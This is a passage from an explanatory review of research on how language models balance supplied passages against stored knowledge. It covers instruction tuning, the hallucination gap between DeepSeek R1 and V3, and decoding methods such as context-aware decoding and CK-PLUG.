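Without decoys, the text mentions only one favourite thing, so a model can find it without recalling the author. With decoys, the Qwen models performed best and improved with size, while Llama barely improved with nearly nine times as many weights.

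I would not build much on that ranking if the scores stood alone, and they rest on very little.

Each score comes from two to five questions, repeated at many text lengths and positions, so a single author whom a model can't recall would change its score a lot. Scores also depended on how much the models could write. With a limit of 32 tokens instead of 64, Qwen2.5 14B's score without decoys fell to 54.5, because its answers opened with a statement that it couldn't find the fact and reached the limit before giving it. Differences within a model family could be just as large. A version of Qwen2.5 7B built for million-token inputs scored 79.4 with three decoys when its input was limited to 128,000 tokens, and 43.2 when it used the full window.

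### Instruction tuning pulls both ways

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning makes a model rely more on supplied text only at first, even though many requests come with a table, an article or an itinerary. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B on three common instruction sets and repeatedly tested them during tuning with text that contradicted their stored knowledge.

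Llama 2's accuracy at answering from passages about fictional world events rose from 40% to almost 90% early in tuning, then declined. It also got better and then worse at following instructions that clash with a famous phrase, such as a request to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". It complied 40% of the time before tuning, 70% at the peak, and less often after that. Its scores on standard benchmarks, including a reading test, kept rising throughout, so a developer who watched only those scores would have had no reason to stop tuning.

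Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of training example. Suppose a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument she played. The model has no stored knowledge of Emmy, so it must use the passage. If the passage is about Einstein instead, the model can answer from the passage or from memory. Early in tuning, the model makes its largest errors on examples like Emmy's, so these dominate the updates and strengthen its use of the passage. Once it handles them well, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples like Einstein's, where using memory reduces the error a little further, and attention moves away from the passage.

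Simpler explanations didn't account for the decline. It remained when the researchers removed facts that appeared in both the tuning data and the tests, and when they kept only the tuning examples that came with a passage (about 30% of one instruction set). Telling the model to prioritize the passage didn't prevent it either.

The remedies had limited success. Goyal and colleagues added examples with altered facts, but these helped only on tasks of the same type. Altered question-and-answer passages, for instance, improved only question answering. They also tried updating only the parts of the attention heads that determine which tokens the model attends to. This raised reliance on the passage in some tests, but it could lower scores on standard benchmarks. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) likewise trains on passages that contradict the model's memory, to make answers more faithful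 to retrieved text.

Kim and colleagues found what appears to be the opposite. They compared two base models with versions tuned on Tulu, one of the three instruction-tuning datasets that Goyal and colleagues used.

| Model | Stored answer, before | Stored answer, after | Passage's answer, before | Passage's answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% | 18.3% | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% | 21.4% | 38.9% | 71.6% |

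The results are compatible, because this comparison includes only the start and end points. In Goyal's tests, Llama 2's overall reliance on the passage rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%, so it too finished slightly above where it began. Two developers could use the same data and get different models by stopping at different points. Instruction tuning also does not shift every model family in the same direction. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it made Ministral-3 answer from memory more often.

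Prompt format complicates such comparisons. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models became worse at using supplied text when the prompt included chat markers. Fouilhé and colleagues left these markers out, so the tests on Ministral-3 couldn't detect this loss. Wang and colleagues also found that examples that depend on supplied text were rare in all three instruction sets they checked. Labelling those examples during tuning made the models better at tasks that require reading.

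In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), tuning only on such examples made Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on the first Llama, more faithful to supplied text but lowered its score for following instructions by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop.

### Two DeepSeek models from one base

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 and its ordinary chat model V3 on the same base model, so differences between them must come from later training or from how they generate answers. In early 2025, on a summarization test that Vectara has since replaced, 14.3% of R1's summaries contained something the source article didn't support, compared with 3.9% of V3's.

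R1's long chain of thought doesn't seem to be the source of the additions in its summaries. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* gave R1's written thoughts to V3 and asked V3 for the summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, to 3.3%, and it fell to 1.5% when V3 was instead told only to think step by step. Other pairs of models also suggest this. OpenAI's o1 was less than one point worse than GPT-4o, while Qwen's reasoning model QwQ was 13 points worse than Qwen2.5-32B. Reasoning training evidently doesn't raise the hallucination rate by a fixed amount, and the details of each developer's method probably matter more.

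Many of R1's additions were true. Given a short text about the television show *Weekly Idol*, R1 called it South Korean, which is correct but wasn't in the text. Five people examined 50 pairs of summaries and found unsupported material in 46 of R1's and 19 of V3's. They judged the additions benign, meaning that a reader would accept or even welcome them, in 33 of the 46 R1 summaries and 7 of the 19 V3 summaries. The other 13 R1 summaries and 12 V3 summaries had harmful additions.

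Vectara had picked pairs on which its detector passed one model and failed the other, so these counts don't give either model's overall rate. But they do show that R1 failed mostly by adding information from its stored knowledge, which a grounding score alone wouldn't reveal. Vectara suspects that R1's training procedure is the cause but has no direct evidence.

This is about as close as outsiders can get to identifying a cause in a commercial family, and it was possible because DeepSeek had published so much about both models. Google hasn't disclosed enough to show why Gemini 3 Pro had more stored knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was less faithful to supplied documents, and the contrasts between GPT and Claude are unexplained for the same reason. Any of the causes described here could have contributed, including cleaner training text, longer windows, a different stopping point or rewards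 for helpful detail. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training text, the mix of their instruction data or the rewards they use, so most differences between these families have no known cause.

### Setting the balance on purpose

Someone who runs an open model can change the balance when the model generates its answer, with no further training. The best-known early method is *context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023). It runs the model with and without the passage and exaggerates the difference. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the passage and $y$ for the next token, the new probability is

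$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_\theta(y \mid x, z) \left( \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} \right)^{\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, nothing changes. Larger values favour whatever the passage made more likely. The method improved the factual consistency of Llama's summaries by 14.3% and helped most when the passage contradicted the model's memory. Goyal and colleagues note that later work found only limited gains from similar methods, especially in instruction-tuned models.

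CK-PLUG, the method of Bi and colleagues, has a setting that works in both directions. It acts only on tokens where Confidence Gain signals a conflict. For those, it combines the model's memory with the passage's effect, using a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} \left( \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} \right)^{1-\beta}.$$

When this setting is 0, only the passage's effect counts, and when it is 1, only memory does. In tests on Llama 3 8B with passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge, changing the setting moved the memorisation ratio from 9.9% to 71.9%. The unmodified model's ratio was 42.1%.

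A worked example shows what both methods cost. Take again the passage that falsely names London as Poland's capital and lowers the model's probability for Warsaw from 95% to 55%. Suppose that another passage correctly names Warsaw but has so much to say about Kraków, a former capital, that it lowers Warsaw to 80%, and that in each case one other city has the rest of the probability. The formulas then give Warsaw these probabilities:

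| Method | After the false passage | After the true passage |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 55% | 80% |
| Context-aware decoding, $\alpha = 1$ | 7% | 46% |
| CK-PLUG, $\beta = 0$ | 6% | 17% |
| CK-PLUG, $\beta = 0.5$ | 53% | 67% |
| CK-PLUG, $\beta = 1$ | 95% | 95% |

Context-aware decoding lets a false passage change the answer where it had previously failed to. It also makes Kraków the top answer in the second case, although memory and passage both favour Warsaw. Setting CK-PLUG to favour memory avoids both errors here, but if Poland had moved its capital last month, the same setting would make the model ignore a passage with the correct answer. Steering the model along an internal direction has the same limit, because someone must still decide which source to trust.

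The effect of such a setting is hard to measure. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports that prompts at the two ends of a scale from memory to context produced answers in different formats. If a scoring program handles one format better than the other, the measured accuracy will change for reasons unrelated to the source of the answer.

Training can set the balance more permanently. Kim and colleagues gave their small network a short second round of training and changed only the share of wrong facts in the text. A network that had relied on memory followed passages more after training on clean text. Training on text with errors had the opposite effect on a network that had followed everything. It began to keep the facts it was confident about, and more errors strengthened the effect. They suggest adding errors to the training text for a system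 that searches the open web and removing them for one that reads a curated legal or medical database. Adding errors is likely to make a system worse at reading facts about new people, as it did with the network in their first experiments.

Knowledgeable-R1 (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, to teach it when to ignore a retrieved passage. The model answers each training question both with the passage and without it. If it answers correctly from memory but incorrectly with the passage, training makes it more likely to give the remembered answer even when the passage is in the prompt. Its developers report that it beat comparison methods by roughly 20% on passages with false information, with no loss when the passages were entirely accurate.

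That would make it the only one of these methods that doesn't reduce performance in the opposite setting, which is plausible because a trained model can learn cues that a fixed formula doesn't use. But those cues depend on the training passages. A model that has learned to spot one kind of false passage may accept a more convincing kind, or reject a true report because it looks like the false ones. The reward also can't train a model to fall back on a fact that its weights don't contain.
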